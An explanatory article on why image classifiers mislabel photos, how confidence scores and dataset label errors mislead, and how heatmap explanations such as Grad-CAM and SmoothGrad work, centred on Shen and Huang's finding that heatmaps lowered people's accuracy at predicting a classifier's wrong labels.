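# How people misread explanations of image classification errors

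## How an image classifier goes wrong and what an explanation offers

An image classifier is a model that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, with a score for each label. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 ordinary, unretouched photos that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, got wrong. ResNet-50 labelled one of them, a photo of a fox squirrel, "sea lion" with a score of 99%. Some software tries to show why a classifier chose a label, for example with a coloured overlay on the photo, a row of similar pictures or a sentence. Researchers call these outputs explanations. Since 2020 they have run experiments on how people interpret them, and have found that people often misunderstand the error.

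A user who asks "Why a sea lion?" may have any of several worries. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) lists some of them. The user may wonder whether the system is inaccurate and it might be time to switch to another, whether this photo was too complicated for any computer, or whether the algorithm has a bias that makes it worse on certain kinds of image. An explanation of one photo might hint at a bias, but it can hardly show how often the system is wrong.

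### From pixels to a label

A computer represents a colour photo of 800 by 600 pixels as 1.44 million whole numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel. The classifier has to turn these into one score per label. The Stanford CS231n lecture *Image Classification* (2025) starts with the simplest method, a linear classifier. It multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, with a separate set of weights for each label. In the lecture's toy example, an image has four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. If the weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, the cat score is −96.8. The lecture's weights for "dog" give 437.9, so "dog" ranks above "cat". A neural network stacks many such layers with simple non-linear steps in between, and it also outputs one raw score per label.

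Raw scores can be of any size, so a function called softmax rescales them into positive numbers that add up to 1. For label *k* with raw score *s*ₖ, the rescaled score is

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the labels. In the lecture's example, a photo of a cat gets raw scores of 3.2 for "cat", 5.1 for "car" and −1.7 for "frog". The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The classifier returns "car", and 0.87 is its confidence score.

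For the cat photo, the training software computes a penalty of 2.04 (−ln 0.13) from the score of the right label, then adjusts the weights to reduce such penalties across the whole training set. Nothing in this procedure specifies which part of a photo should count. The label applies to the entire image, so whatever usually surrounds an object can become evidence for it. Hendrycks and colleagues found classifiers that associated wood with nails, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and snow with shovels. A wrong label that arises this way is a background error. In a look-alike error, the object itself resembles members of another class, as one small brown bird resembles another.

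### Why a wrong label can have a high score

A softmax score of 99% means that one label's raw score is well ahead of the others on the list, but it is easy to misread as meaning that the classifier is almost certainly right. Adding the same amount to every raw score doesn't change the softmax scores, so an image that fits every label badly can still produce a high score for the label that fits least badly. With only two labels, a lead of 5 points in raw score is enough to produce a softmax score of 99%.

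Classifiers also usually have no label for "none of these". Hendrycks and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on images of things outside its 1,000 classes. It returned "jellyfish" for a picture of the photosphere (the visible surface of the sun) and "jigsaw puzzle" for one of verdigris (the green crust on old copper), each with a score of 99%.

The score might still be a decent guide if the classifier were well calibrated, meaning that its scores matched how often it is right. Predictions made with 80% confidence would then be correct about 80% of the time (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025, *Beyond Overconfidence*). Softmax does not guarantee calibration, and the convolutional networks of the 2010s were systematically overconfident. Hekler and colleagues found that current designs such as ConvNeXt tend to be underconfident on images like those in their training data. Unfamiliar images generally raise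 confidence relative to accuracy, which makes the older models extremely overconfident but leaves the newer ones mostly close to calibrated or slightly overconfident. The squirrel at 99% reflects the overconfidence of older models, and it comes from a collection that its makers filtered for photos ResNet-50 gets wrong.

Engineers can correct the scores afterwards. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all raw scores by one constant, which changes the confidence but not the winning label. For ConvNeXt, it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.4 percentage points to 1.6. But Hekler and colleagues found that such corrections could make calibration worse on badly distorted images. Calibration also describes predictions as a group, so a perfectly calibrated classifier is still wrong on one in a hundred of the photos it scores at 0.99, and the score can't be used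 to tell which one.

### When the "correct" answer is wrong

In research, a classifier is usually counted as wrong when its label differs from the one in the dataset, but the dataset may itself be mistaken. Much of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes whose labels date from 2012. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled its 50,000 validation images, which researchers normally use to test classifiers. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and that 3.8% of the images contained nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, so any single label for them is somewhat arbitrary. One photo of a suspension bridge is labelled "pier", so a classifier that correctly answers "suspension bridge" is marked wrong.

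A dataset label error, where the dataset's label is wrong, can look like a misclassification, where the classifier's label is wrong. Label errors are more common among a classifier's apparent failures than among images overall, because good classifiers disagree with wrong labels. Guo (2026) counted them in *Hard or Mislabeled?* using new annotations. One ResNet-50 disagrees with the dataset label on a quarter of the validation images, and the dataset label is wrong for 28% of those, compared with 11.1% of all the images. Among images where all 66 classifiers in one comparison disagree with the dataset label, 61% have a wrong dataset label. These rates depend on who relabels the images. An earlier relabelling by other people found an overall rate of 15.7%, and the two relabellings agree on whether the dataset label is right for only 86% of images.

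An experimenter who picks "errors" from ImageNet by comparing the classifier's labels with the dataset's will therefore, unless somebody checks them, include a fair number of photos that the classifier got right. A person who finds the explanation for one of these photos persuasive has not misread it. Shen and Huang allowed for this when they sorted 1,000 images that their classifier had apparently got wrong into five groups, one of which was incorrect dataset labels. The other four were look-alikes, photos with several objects, cases where the classifier seemed to go by one part of an object (a restaurant's dome that resembles the canopy of a rickshaw), and background errors, such as the label "shower curtain" for a bathroom with no curtain. The groups are sensible, but the researchers inferred each cause from how the photo looked, whereas an explanation is supposed to supply the real cause.

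### The kinds of explanation

The most common kind of explanation is the heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map. It is laid over the image and marks the regions that some method rates as important for a label. For the squirrel, it would mark the regions rated as important for "sea lion".

An example-based explanation shows training images that the classifier treats as similar to the one in question. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) created explanations of this kind for a simulated AI that judged the fat content of meals. Each explanation showed four photos below the original that the AI "categorizes as similar to the one above". For a plate of churros with chocolate, the four photos showed sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a reader who compared the pictures could work out what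 had gone wrong.

A counterfactual image is an altered version of the photo that the classifier would label differently. For example, the squirrel picture could be changed just enough to turn the label from "sea lion" to "fox squirrel". Other explanations name parts or concepts. Buçinca and colleagues' other design listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and in one faulty case it listed avocados and bacon when the plate held apples and beets. Free-text explanations give a reason, in a sentence or two, why the label supposedly fits.

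Most heatmaps are post-hoc explanations, meaning that researchers compute them separately on a finished classifier without changing it. GradCAM, which many of the experiments use, is one such method. The alternative is to build a classifier whose calculations a person can follow, and *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) describes several. BagNet adds up the evidence for each label from small regions of the image, so its heatmap shows the values whose sum decides the label. ProtoPNet stores small patches of training photos, called prototypes, ten for each of 200 bird species. It finds the region of a new photo that best matches each prototype and predicts the species with the highest weighted total of similarity scores. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each node whether the prototype is present in the image.

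These models avoid a weakness of post-hoc methods, which calculate the explanation separately from the decision, so the two may not agree. But their explanations can still be hard for people to follow. The ProtoTree model for birds has 511 decision nodes, and pilot participants found it overwhelming. Kim and colleagues therefore simplified the explanations they showed people. For ProtoTree, they asked people to work through only the last two decisions, and for ProtoPNet, they showed the matching patches and left out most of the technical detail.

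### Faithful and convincing explanations

Faithfulness, which some papers call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the classifier's output. Whether people find the explanation convincing is a separate property, which researchers often call plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language software, distinguishes the two and gives an example that also applies to images. In it, a second program learns to explain the first program's answers from explanations written by people. Its sentences will sound human, but they may have nothing to do with how the first program reached its answer. For the squirrel, such a program might well mention sleek fur and flippers, because that is what people write about sea lions, even if the label came from the background.

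The difference between a faithful explanation and a plausible one matters more than usual when the label is wrong. If snow produced the label "shovel", a faithful heatmap covers the snow. This looks absurd, which gives the reader a reason to reject the label. A heatmap covering a vaguely shovel-shaped object would be more convincing but would hide the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, at least where somebody has to act on it.

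But faithfulness alone does not make a reader notice an error. One of the photos that Volkov and colleagues relabelled shows a sidewinder previously labelled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that non-experts can barely tell from a sidewinder. A classifier that made the same mistake might well have used only the snake's body. A faithful heatmap would then cover the snake and look just as good under either label.

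Researchers cannot establish faithfulness by asking people. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), reviewing earlier work on text explanations, notes that several researchers have argued that human ratings capture only how persuasive an explanation is. Researchers usually check faithfulness computationally, for example by removing the regions that an explanation marks as important and recording whether the classifier's score falls. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of these checks measures faithfulness directly and that they can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

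### Three tests of understanding

Whether an explanation helps anyone is a question about people, and the experiments put it in three main ways.

In forward simulation, a person predicts what label the classifier will give without being shown it. Shen and Huang adapted this to errors. Their participants saw a photo and its correct label, learned that an algorithm had got it wrong, and picked the algorithm's answer from five options. The reasoning is that people can name what is in a photo without help, but to guess the wrong label they have to consider how the classifier works. That is mostly fair, but the other four options were drawn at random from the rest of ImageNet's labels, so someone who knows nothing about classifiers could often find the answer by picking the option that looks most like the object. The test measures how well a person can anticipate the classifier, which Baer and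 colleagues treat as one of several abilities that make up understanding, along with putting the classifier's rule into words.

In an accept-or-reject task, participants see the classifier's answer and judge whether it is right, which is closer to ordinary use. The task measures how much people rely on the classifier, including how often they accept wrong answers, which is called overreliance. However, people can often do the task without the explanation, since anyone who recognises a squirrel will reject the label "sea lion". Kim and colleagues addressed this by using bird species that most people cannot tell apart and by hiding the names of the labels. In their version, called the agreement task, participants rate how confident they are in a single prediction based on its explanation.

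A person who believes every explanation would do very well on that task whenever the classifier was right. Kim and colleagues therefore added a distinction task, in which participants see four possible labels for one photo, each with its own explanation, and pick the correct label. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The task tests whether people can tell the explanation of a correct label from the explanations of incorrect ones.

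A good result on one of these tests may not carry over to another. Someone may know that a classifier tends to label snowy scenes "shovel" and still have no view on whether a particular label is right. Buçinca and colleagues argue that a prediction task also forces people to study the AI and its explanation, whereas people making their own decisions can ignore both, and often do because thinking takes effort.

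Many studies also ask people how well they understood the classifier or how much they trust it. Buçinca and colleagues, for example, asked participants to rate from one to five how much they trusted the AI to judge how fatty a meal was. Such ratings may help predict whether people will use a system, but they record impressions, and a fluent explanation can make people feel sure they understood the classifier even if they didn't. Baer and colleagues therefore distinguish perceived from demonstrated understanding and treat any link between them as something to test. Higher trust ratings are also not always better, because an explanation that raises trust when the label is wrong does harm.

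## The experiment in which explanations made people worse at guessing wrong labels

In 2020, Shen and Huang tested whether heatmaps help people anticipate an image classifier's mistakes, as an explanation of how it works should. They ran two experiments with 400 ImageNet photos and 150 people. In both, people who saw heatmaps were less likely to identify the classifier's wrong label than people who saw only the photo.

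### The task

The classifier labeled about 79% of photos correctly, and Shen and Huang picked photos at random from those it mislabeled. Participants knew the correct label and tried to pick the classifier's wrong label ("carousel" in the sample task) from five options, a task called forward simulation. The other four options were random. Blind guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

In the heatmap condition, the page also showed five heatmaps of the photo, made with three methods. Three came from ExtremalPerturb, which searches for a small part of the photo that is enough to keep the classifier's output stable. Shen and Huang set it to keep 20%, 40% and 50% of the photo, and blacked out the rest. The other two came from GradCAM, which works from the network's inner layers, and SmoothGrad, which averages the results for many noisy copies of the photo. The page introduced all five as pictures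 that "try to show how the algorithm sees this image" and described each in everyday language. Participants saw either all five or none.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and they earned five cents per photo. Shen and Huang admitted only workers in the United States with at least 3,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%. They wanted participants to represent general users, with no training in how neural networks make mistakes.

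### Two experiments with the same result

For Experiment 1, Shen and Huang divided 200 photos into two sets of 100 and showed heatmaps with only one set. Nine workers answered for each photo, which gave 900 answers per condition. Workers picked the classifier's label 73% of the time with heatmaps and 81% without. Of the 45 workers, 36 did both kinds of task, but the photos in the two conditions were different.

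In Experiment 2, Shen and Huang used the same 200 new photos in both conditions, with five workers per photo in each. No worker could take part in both conditions. Accuracy was 0.63 with heatmaps and 0.73 without. The difference was statistically significant in both experiments (p < 0.05 in the first, p < 0.01 in the second).

Shen and Huang describe the fall in accuracy as "roughly 10%" in their abstract. It was 8 percentage points in Experiment 1, where wrong guesses rose from 19% to 27%, and 10 points in Experiment 2, where they rose from 27% to 37%.

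Each experiment makes up for the other's main weakness. The gap in Experiment 1 could come from harder photos in the heatmap set, but Experiment 2 used identical photos with and without heatmaps. The gap in Experiment 2 could come from less careful workers in the heatmap group, since 42 people answered with heatmaps and 63 others without, but in Experiment 1 largely the same people did both. Explaining both gaps as accidents would therefore require a different accident in each experiment.

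### Results for the five types of error

Shen and Huang also broke the results down by their five types of error to see when heatmaps help. The tape player, kuvasz and bee-fly examples below come from *When does dough become a bagel?*, in which Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed the remaining ImageNet mistakes of a much more accurate classifier.

- **Part of an object:** the restaurant dome that resembles a rickshaw's canopy.
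- **Several objects:** a photo with the dataset label "tape player", for which the classifier answered "cassette", which was also there.
- **Look-alike:** a kuvasz that the classifier took for a Great Pyrenees. Both are breeds of large white dog.
- **Background:** "shower curtain" for a bathroom that has no curtain.
- **Dataset label error:** an insect with the dataset label "bee" that the classifier called a fly. It is a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly.

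The table gives the share of correct guesses for each type, with the number of photos in brackets.

| Type of error | Experiment 1, heatmaps | Experiment 1, no heatmaps | Experiment 2, heatmaps | Experiment 2, no heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of an object | 0.77 (29) | 0.76 (25) | 0.57 (44) | 0.52 (44) |
| Several objects | 0.83 (23) | 0.77 (10) | 0.74 (20) | 0.71 (20) |
| Look-alike | 0.71 (28) | 0.87 (47) | 0.66 (112) | 0.84 (112) |
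| Background | 0.54 (15) | 0.75 (12) | 0.41 (18) | 0.59 (18) |
| Dataset label error | 0.71 (5) | 0.78 (6) | 0.67 (6) | 0.77 (6) |
| All | 0.73 (100) | 0.81 (100) | 0.63 (200) | 0.73 (200) |

Accuracy was significantly lower with heatmaps for look-alike and background errors in both experiments. It was slightly higher with heatmaps for the part-of-an-object and several-objects photos both times, but those differences could easily be due to chance. The five or six photos with dataset label errors are too few to support a conclusion about that category.

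### Where the fall came from

How much each type contributes to the overall fall depends on how common it is as well as on how far accuracy dropped. In Experiment 2, where both conditions used the same photos, the contribution of a type is its share of the photos multiplied by the change in accuracy:

- look-alike: 112/200 × (0.66 − 0.84) = −0.101
- background: 18/200 × (0.41 − 0.59) = −0.016
- part of an object: 44/200 × (0.57 − 0.52) = +0.011
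- several objects: 20/200 × (0.74 − 0.71) = +0.003
- dataset label error: 6/200 × (0.67 − 0.77) = −0.003

The total is −0.106, which matches the reported fall from 0.73 to 0.63 apart from rounding. Look-alike errors account for nearly all of the fall, about 10 percentage points. Background errors add about 1.6 points, and the other three types together offset about 1. Workers gave 560 answers about the look-alike photos in each condition, and got roughly 470 right without heatmaps and 370 right with them.

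Accuracy on background errors fell just as steeply, by 18 points, but the evidence is much weaker. With 18 photos, there were 90 answers per condition, so the difference is about 16 answers. The 21-point fall in Experiment 1 supports this result, though it comes from comparing 15 photos with 12 different ones.

Experiment 1 needs a further check because the types were unevenly split. The set without heatmaps had 47 look-alikes, which people guess easily when they see only the photo, and the set with heatmaps had 28. That alone would tend to lower the heatmap group's score. To correct for it, one can take the heatmap group's accuracy on each type and weight it by the other group's mix:

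0.25 × 0.77 + 0.10 × 0.83 + 0.47 × 0.71 + 0.12 × 0.54 + 0.06 × 0.71 ≈ 0.72

The comparison is then 0.72 against 0.81, a slightly wider gap than before. Applying the heatmap group's mix to both groups instead gives 0.73 against 0.79. So the mix explains at most about 2 of the 8 points. Photos within a type could still differ in difficulty, and only Experiment 2 addresses that possibility.

The effect differs so much by type of error that the size of the overall fall depends on which errors a classifier makes. Look-alikes made up 47% of the 400 photos across the two experiments. They are probably at least as common among the errors of better classifiers. Of the 378 mistakes that Vasudevan and colleagues confirmed, 64% were confusions between similar classes on the list. In another 14%, the object was not on the list but resembled something that was, such as a chinchilla labeled a hamster. A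 further 14% were errors where the classifier may have relied on the surroundings or given a label quite unlike the object.

There is some reason to doubt how the photos were sorted. Shen and Huang classed only 17 of the 400 photos (4%) as dataset label errors, while Guo found 28% for a ResNet-50 with a similar error rate. Some of the "look-alike errors" were therefore probably photos that the classifier had got right, and participants read that the correct answer was a mistake. Both conditions used the same photos in Experiment 2, so the difference between them remains, but the 18-point fall partly concerns cases where there was no error to understand.

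### Why heatmaps may have made guessing harder

Shen and Huang offer three hypotheses for this result. The heatmaps may not capture the classifier's behaviour well enough to help people reason about its errors. The heatmap format may also be unsuitable, because a small change inside the network can alter the label without noticeably changing the heatmap. Finally, the methods may work poorly specifically on the photos that the classifier mislabelled.

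The second hypothesis fits look-alikes well. Someone who asks why the classifier confused two dog breeds wants to know why it chose one rather than the other. A heatmap that just covers the animal fits either label, as with the sidewinder and the viper. Shen and Huang (2021) cited their own result in *Explaining the Road Not Taken* and then took up this kind of question. They compared 43 questions that users ask about AI systems with 218 papers on explaining language software. Many users wanted to know why a system had predicted one thing instead of another, but only three of the papers focused on explanations that could answer this.

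All three hypotheses explain why heatmaps might fail to help, but in this experiment they made people worse at guessing the wrong labels. A participant who finds the heatmaps useless can ignore them and go by the photo, and should then do about as well as someone who never saw them. To explain the worse performance, we have to assume that people relied on the heatmaps and neglected better evidence.

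Plain resemblance may have been the better guide. It is a strong clue when the classifier's wrong label is a look-alike and the other options are random. Suppose the classifier has confused two breeds of dog. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so the chance that none of the four random options is a dog, leaving the classifier's answer as the only one, is about (880/998)⁴, or 60%. For an object with just five other look-alike classes, the chance that none of them is among the random options is 98%.

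Experiments on stranger images confirm that people can guess a machine's label from resemblance. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) used 48 abstract patterns generated by an algorithm to fool AlexNet, an early image classifier. AlexNet called one orange-yellow blob a bagel. When people chose between AlexNet's label and a random label from another pattern, they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. Zhou and Firestone then replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". Agreement fell to 62%, according to *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020).

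Dujmović and colleagues then varied the options, giving people four labels for each of ten patterns. When the alternatives were random, people chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time. A second group chose among labels that all shared some visible feature with the pattern. For a bright orange curve that the machine labeled a volcano, the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". This group chose the machine's label only 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. Most of people's apparent insight into the machine therefore depended on how the researchers chose the wrong options. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to Shen and Huang's photos, which show real things, because the patterns are artificial.

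Heatmaps could interfere by making workers doubt the obvious answer. A worker who sees a large white dog labelled "kuvasz" and finds one other dog among the options will pick it. A worker who also sees five heatmaps, with a note that they show how the algorithm sees the photo, may suspect a less obvious answer. The smallest mask leaves a fifth of the photo visible, perhaps a patch of pale fur, and one of the random options may well look more like that patch than another dog does. This is an inference, because Shen and Huang did not report asking workers why they chose an answer and did not vary the options.

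The results by type mostly agree with this hypothesis. Asking what the visible part looks like is a good strategy when the classifier really did rely on one part of an object, and accuracy on those photos did not fall. Accuracy also did not fall when the photo contained several objects and a heatmap could pick out the second one. The first and third hypotheses fit these results less well, because every photo was an apparent misclassification, yet accuracy clearly fell for only two types. Explaining that difference would require the further assumption that the heatmaps are worse for those two types.

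Background errors are harder to account for. An empty bathroom doesn't look like a shower curtain, but "shower curtain" is probably the only option that belongs in a bathroom, and a worker who studies fragments of the room might miss this. But a faithful heatmap of a background error marks the background, which should be a useful hint. Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* and concluded that heatmaps generally do help people notice when a classifier relies on something other than the object. Shen and Huang's result for 45 background photos goes against this, possibly because the sample was small.

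If resemblance is the explanation, the fall in accuracy is weaker evidence than it first appears that heatmaps made people understand the classifier less. People without heatmaps may have made better use of a clue that was there only because the other options were random, without knowing more about the classifier. A user with a mislabelled photo normally sees the wrong label and has no need to guess it. Still, the workers with heatmaps had the same clue and used it less well, which would be a real drawback of showing heatmaps, though a different one from reducing understanding of the classifier.

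### How far the result can be trusted

Shen and Huang point out that their sample was small, since their classifier mislabeled more than 10,000 photos in ImageNet's validation set alone. This matters little for the overall result, because the precision of an average depends on the number of photos and hardly at all on what fraction of the total they are. Two hundred randomly chosen photos are enough to detect a 10-point difference. The small numbers are a serious problem only for the rarer types.

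The small number of workers is a bigger concern. In Experiment 2, 42 people gave the 1,000 answers with heatmaps, about 24 each, so a few careless people could lower the accuracy on many photos at once. The significance tests compare photos and don't account for this. But careless workers should do worse on every type of photo, and the heatmap group did slightly better on two of the five types.

Low pay could also have discouraged workers from studying the five heatmaps and their descriptions. At five cents per photo, someone who spent 30 seconds on each earned $6 an hour, and someone who spent a minute earned $3. Workers who skipped the heatmaps would have scored like the other group. Those who glanced at them may have done worse, because they spent less time on the photo and learned little from the heatmaps. A developer trying to fix a classifier has more reason to look closely, and the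 experiments can't show how well such a person would do.

Shen and Huang acknowledge that the five heatmaps, all shown on one page, might have interfered with one another, and that a single good one might have done better. Müller's review includes reports of slower work and mental overload among people using heatmaps. It also shows that the choice of method sometimes matters a great deal. In one study, people could tell with GradCAM that a classifier relied on an unwanted feature of its data, but did no better than chance with another method. But in several studies in the review, people given a set of heatmaps for each image, arranged for example as a tree, did better than those given a single standard one. Five heatmaps of the same photo without such an arrangement may require the effort of reading a set but provide little of the benefit.

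*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six methods separately, including GradCAM and SmoothGrad. On a set of ImageNet photos chosen to study errors, none of the six beat having no explanation. It is therefore unlikely that Shen and Huang hid the benefit of a helpful GradCAM or SmoothGrad map by showing it with less helpful ones, though ExtremalPerturb was not among the six.

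The evidence that heatmaps don't help people predict this kind of error is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do harm. Müller's review shows the same pattern. Of the 47 studies that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 33 reported no effect in at least one condition, 26 reported a benefit and 14 reported harm, with many studies counted more than once. Among the studies that asked people to predict an AI's output, none found a consistent benefit, and Müller lists only Shen and Huang's as finding heatmaps harmful overall.

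## How heatmaps are computed and what they leave out

The five heatmaps in Shen and Huang's experiments came from three methods: Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and extremal perturbation. All three start from a photo, a trained classifier and one label, but they calculate importance differently, so a bright patch in one kind of map doesn't mean the same thing as a bright patch in another.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) described a heatmap method for convolutional networks, the dominant kind of image classifier at the time. Each layer of such a network turns the photo into a stack of small grids called channels. Each number in a grid measures how strongly one part of the photo matches the pattern that channel detects, such as a texture or a part of an object. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, because its channels respond to fairly complex patterns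 but still preserve location. In VGG, a widely used network of the 2010s, each grid in that layer has 14 by 14 squares.

The software starts from a label, usually the one the classifier returned, and calculates gradients. A gradient measures how much an output would change in response to a small change in an input. Here the output is the label's raw score *s*, before softmax, and the inputs are the numbers in the channels. For each channel *k*, Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all *Z* squares of the grid to get a single weight:

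αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*s* / ∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

where *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the value of the channel in row *i* and column *j*. A positive weight means that more of the channel's pattern would raise the label's score. Grad-CAM then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds up the results square by square, and replaces negative totals with zero:

*H*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative totals because those squares probably belong to other objects. Finally, the software stretches the small grid to the size of the photo and colours it. In their Grad-CAM pictures, red marks the regions that count most towards the label, but one figure also includes maps from another method in which blue marks the evidence.

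### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has mistaken a kuvasz for a Great Pyrenees in a photo that also shows a soccer ball. Its last layer has only two channels, each with a 2-by-2 grid. One channel responds to pale fur and the other to dark spots, which appear on the dog's face (top left) and on the ball (bottom right). For simplicity, suppose the network multiplies every value in a channel by that channel's weight for a label, then adds up the results from both channels to get the label's raw score. The gradient is then the same in every square of a channel, so Grad-CAM's average for that channel is its weight.

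| Square | Pale fur | Dark spots | Great Pyrenees (weights 2.0 and 1.0) | Kuvasz (weights 1.6 and 0.9) | Soccer ball (weights −1.0 and 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 2 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Top right | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | −1.0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 4.0 | 3.2 | −2.0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Raw score | | | 15.0 | 12.3 | 0.0 |

The top-left value for Great Pyrenees, for example, is 2.0 × 3 + 1.0 × 2 = 8.0. Softmax turns the three raw scores into about 94% for Great Pyrenees, 6% for kuvasz and almost 0% for soccer ball.

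Display software usually divides a map by its highest value. The Great Pyrenees map becomes 1.00, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.13, and the kuvasz map becomes 1.00, 0.24, 0.48 and 0.14. Nobody could tell these apart by their colours. The maps are so similar because the scores for the two breeds depend on the same channels in nearly the same proportions. If the proportions were exactly equal, the rescaled maps would be identical. Each map shows that the evidence lies mostly on the dog's face, but not which breed it favours.

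The soccer ball's map differs because its label relies on the other channel. After the negative values become zero, the map is brightest on the ball, where it is as red as the Great Pyrenees map is on the dog's face, although one label scored 0 and the other 15. *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) makes this point about maps from another method, Guided Backprop. Those maps marked nearly the same pixels for different objects in one photo, and rescaling hid any difference in strength.

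### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad works directly with the pixels. For each pixel, the software calculates how much a tiny change in its value would change the label's raw score. A map of these gradients usually looks speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the photo. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that this is because the gradients jump around even between photos that look identical to people. Their remedy is to add random noise to the photo many times and average the maps:

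*M*smooth(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *M*(*x* + noise)

Here *x* is the photo, *M* is the gradient map and *n* is the number of noisy copies. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel value range generally gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies made little further visible difference.

Gradients can be positive or negative, but the sign is hard to interpret. Brightening a pixel may lower the score for "ball" if the ball is dark and raise it if the ball is pale. For ImageNet photos, Smilkov and colleagues therefore show only the size of the gradient. A bright pixel in the heatmap means that the label's score is sensitive to that pixel, whether its content counted for or against the label. A dark pixel in the heatmap may still be important. If a dog's ear has already raised the score about as far as it can, changing the ear slightly has little effect on the score, so the gradient there is close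 to zero.

Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps to compare theirs with, so they chose the noise level by eye and judged the results partly by whether the highlights fell only on the object. By that standard, a map that correctly highlights the background would look bad even when the background caused the error. They also acknowledge that the original speckle could reflect how the network works. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), the averaging also adds some noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, because the noisy copies include pixel values outside the valid range.

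### Extremal perturbation

Extremal perturbation blurs parts of a photo and measures how a label's score changes. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) keep a fixed share of the photo sharp, say 10%, and blur the rest. Software then adjusts the shape and position of the sharp region over 1,600 steps to maximize the label's raw score. They repeat this for areas from 5% to 80% and choose the smallest area that scores at least as high as the full photo. For one photo of a porcupine, a region covering about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image.

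The resulting picture has no colour scale. It shows the sharp region and blacks out everything else, although the classifier received blurred pixels there. Shen and Huang fixed the areas in advance, so a large part of a photo could be black in their experiments even if it affected the classifier's output.

The visible region is enough to support the label, but the label may not depend on it. In a photo of two white dogs, one dog may be enough for the label "Great Pyrenees", but the classifier might well return the same label if that dog were blurred. Fong and colleagues also describe a reverse version, which looks for the region whose removal lowers the score most and could produce quite a different heatmap for the same photo.

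### Where the evidence lies, but not what it is

A heatmap can fail a reader by misrepresenting what the classifier used, leaving out a detail the reader needs, or showing something other than what the reader wants to know. These faults need different remedies, and a more accurate calculation helps only with the first.

The Great Pyrenees map in the worked example is accurate. Its values add up to the raw score, so it shows exactly how much each square contributed. It also meets the definition of a faithful explanation in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which requires identifying all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. But the 8.0 on the dog's face consists of 6.0 from pale fur and 2.0 from dark spots, and the map shows only the total. A developer can't tell from the map whether the classifier relies too much on fur colour.

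The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says a network is "looking at" pixels with large gradients. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) objects that knowing where a network is looking doesn't tell the user what the network does with that part of the image. In its example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" could be essentially the same for a single picture of a dog.

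Selvaraju and colleagues knew that their map for "tiger cat" located the cat but was too coarse to show why the network had chosen that kind of cat. They multiplied it by a map from Guided Backprop, which works at the level of pixels and discards negative gradients as it passes back through the network. The combined picture, called Guided Grad-CAM, showed the cat's stripes. These looked like the missing detail, but later tests raised doubts about where the stripes in the picture came from.

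Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, examined how much heatmaps for competing labels overlap. They computed maps for a classifier's top two labels on the same ImageNet photo and tested whether the typical overlap between the most important 5% of pixels in each was below half. For Grad-CAM, they could not show that it was below half on ResNet-50, VGG-19 or ConvNeXt. The p-values of 1 for ResNet-50 and VGG-19 suggest that the overlap was mostly above half.

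The fourth network, DenseNet-201, gave clearly different maps for the two labels when Williamson and colleagues used its last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels are active for a typical class. The difference disappeared when they used a later layer, where about 1,000 are active. So whether a Grad-CAM map distinguishes between labels can depend on the choice of layer, which the reader never sees. They tested only photos that the classifiers had labelled correctly, and the overlap between maps may be different for misclassified ones.

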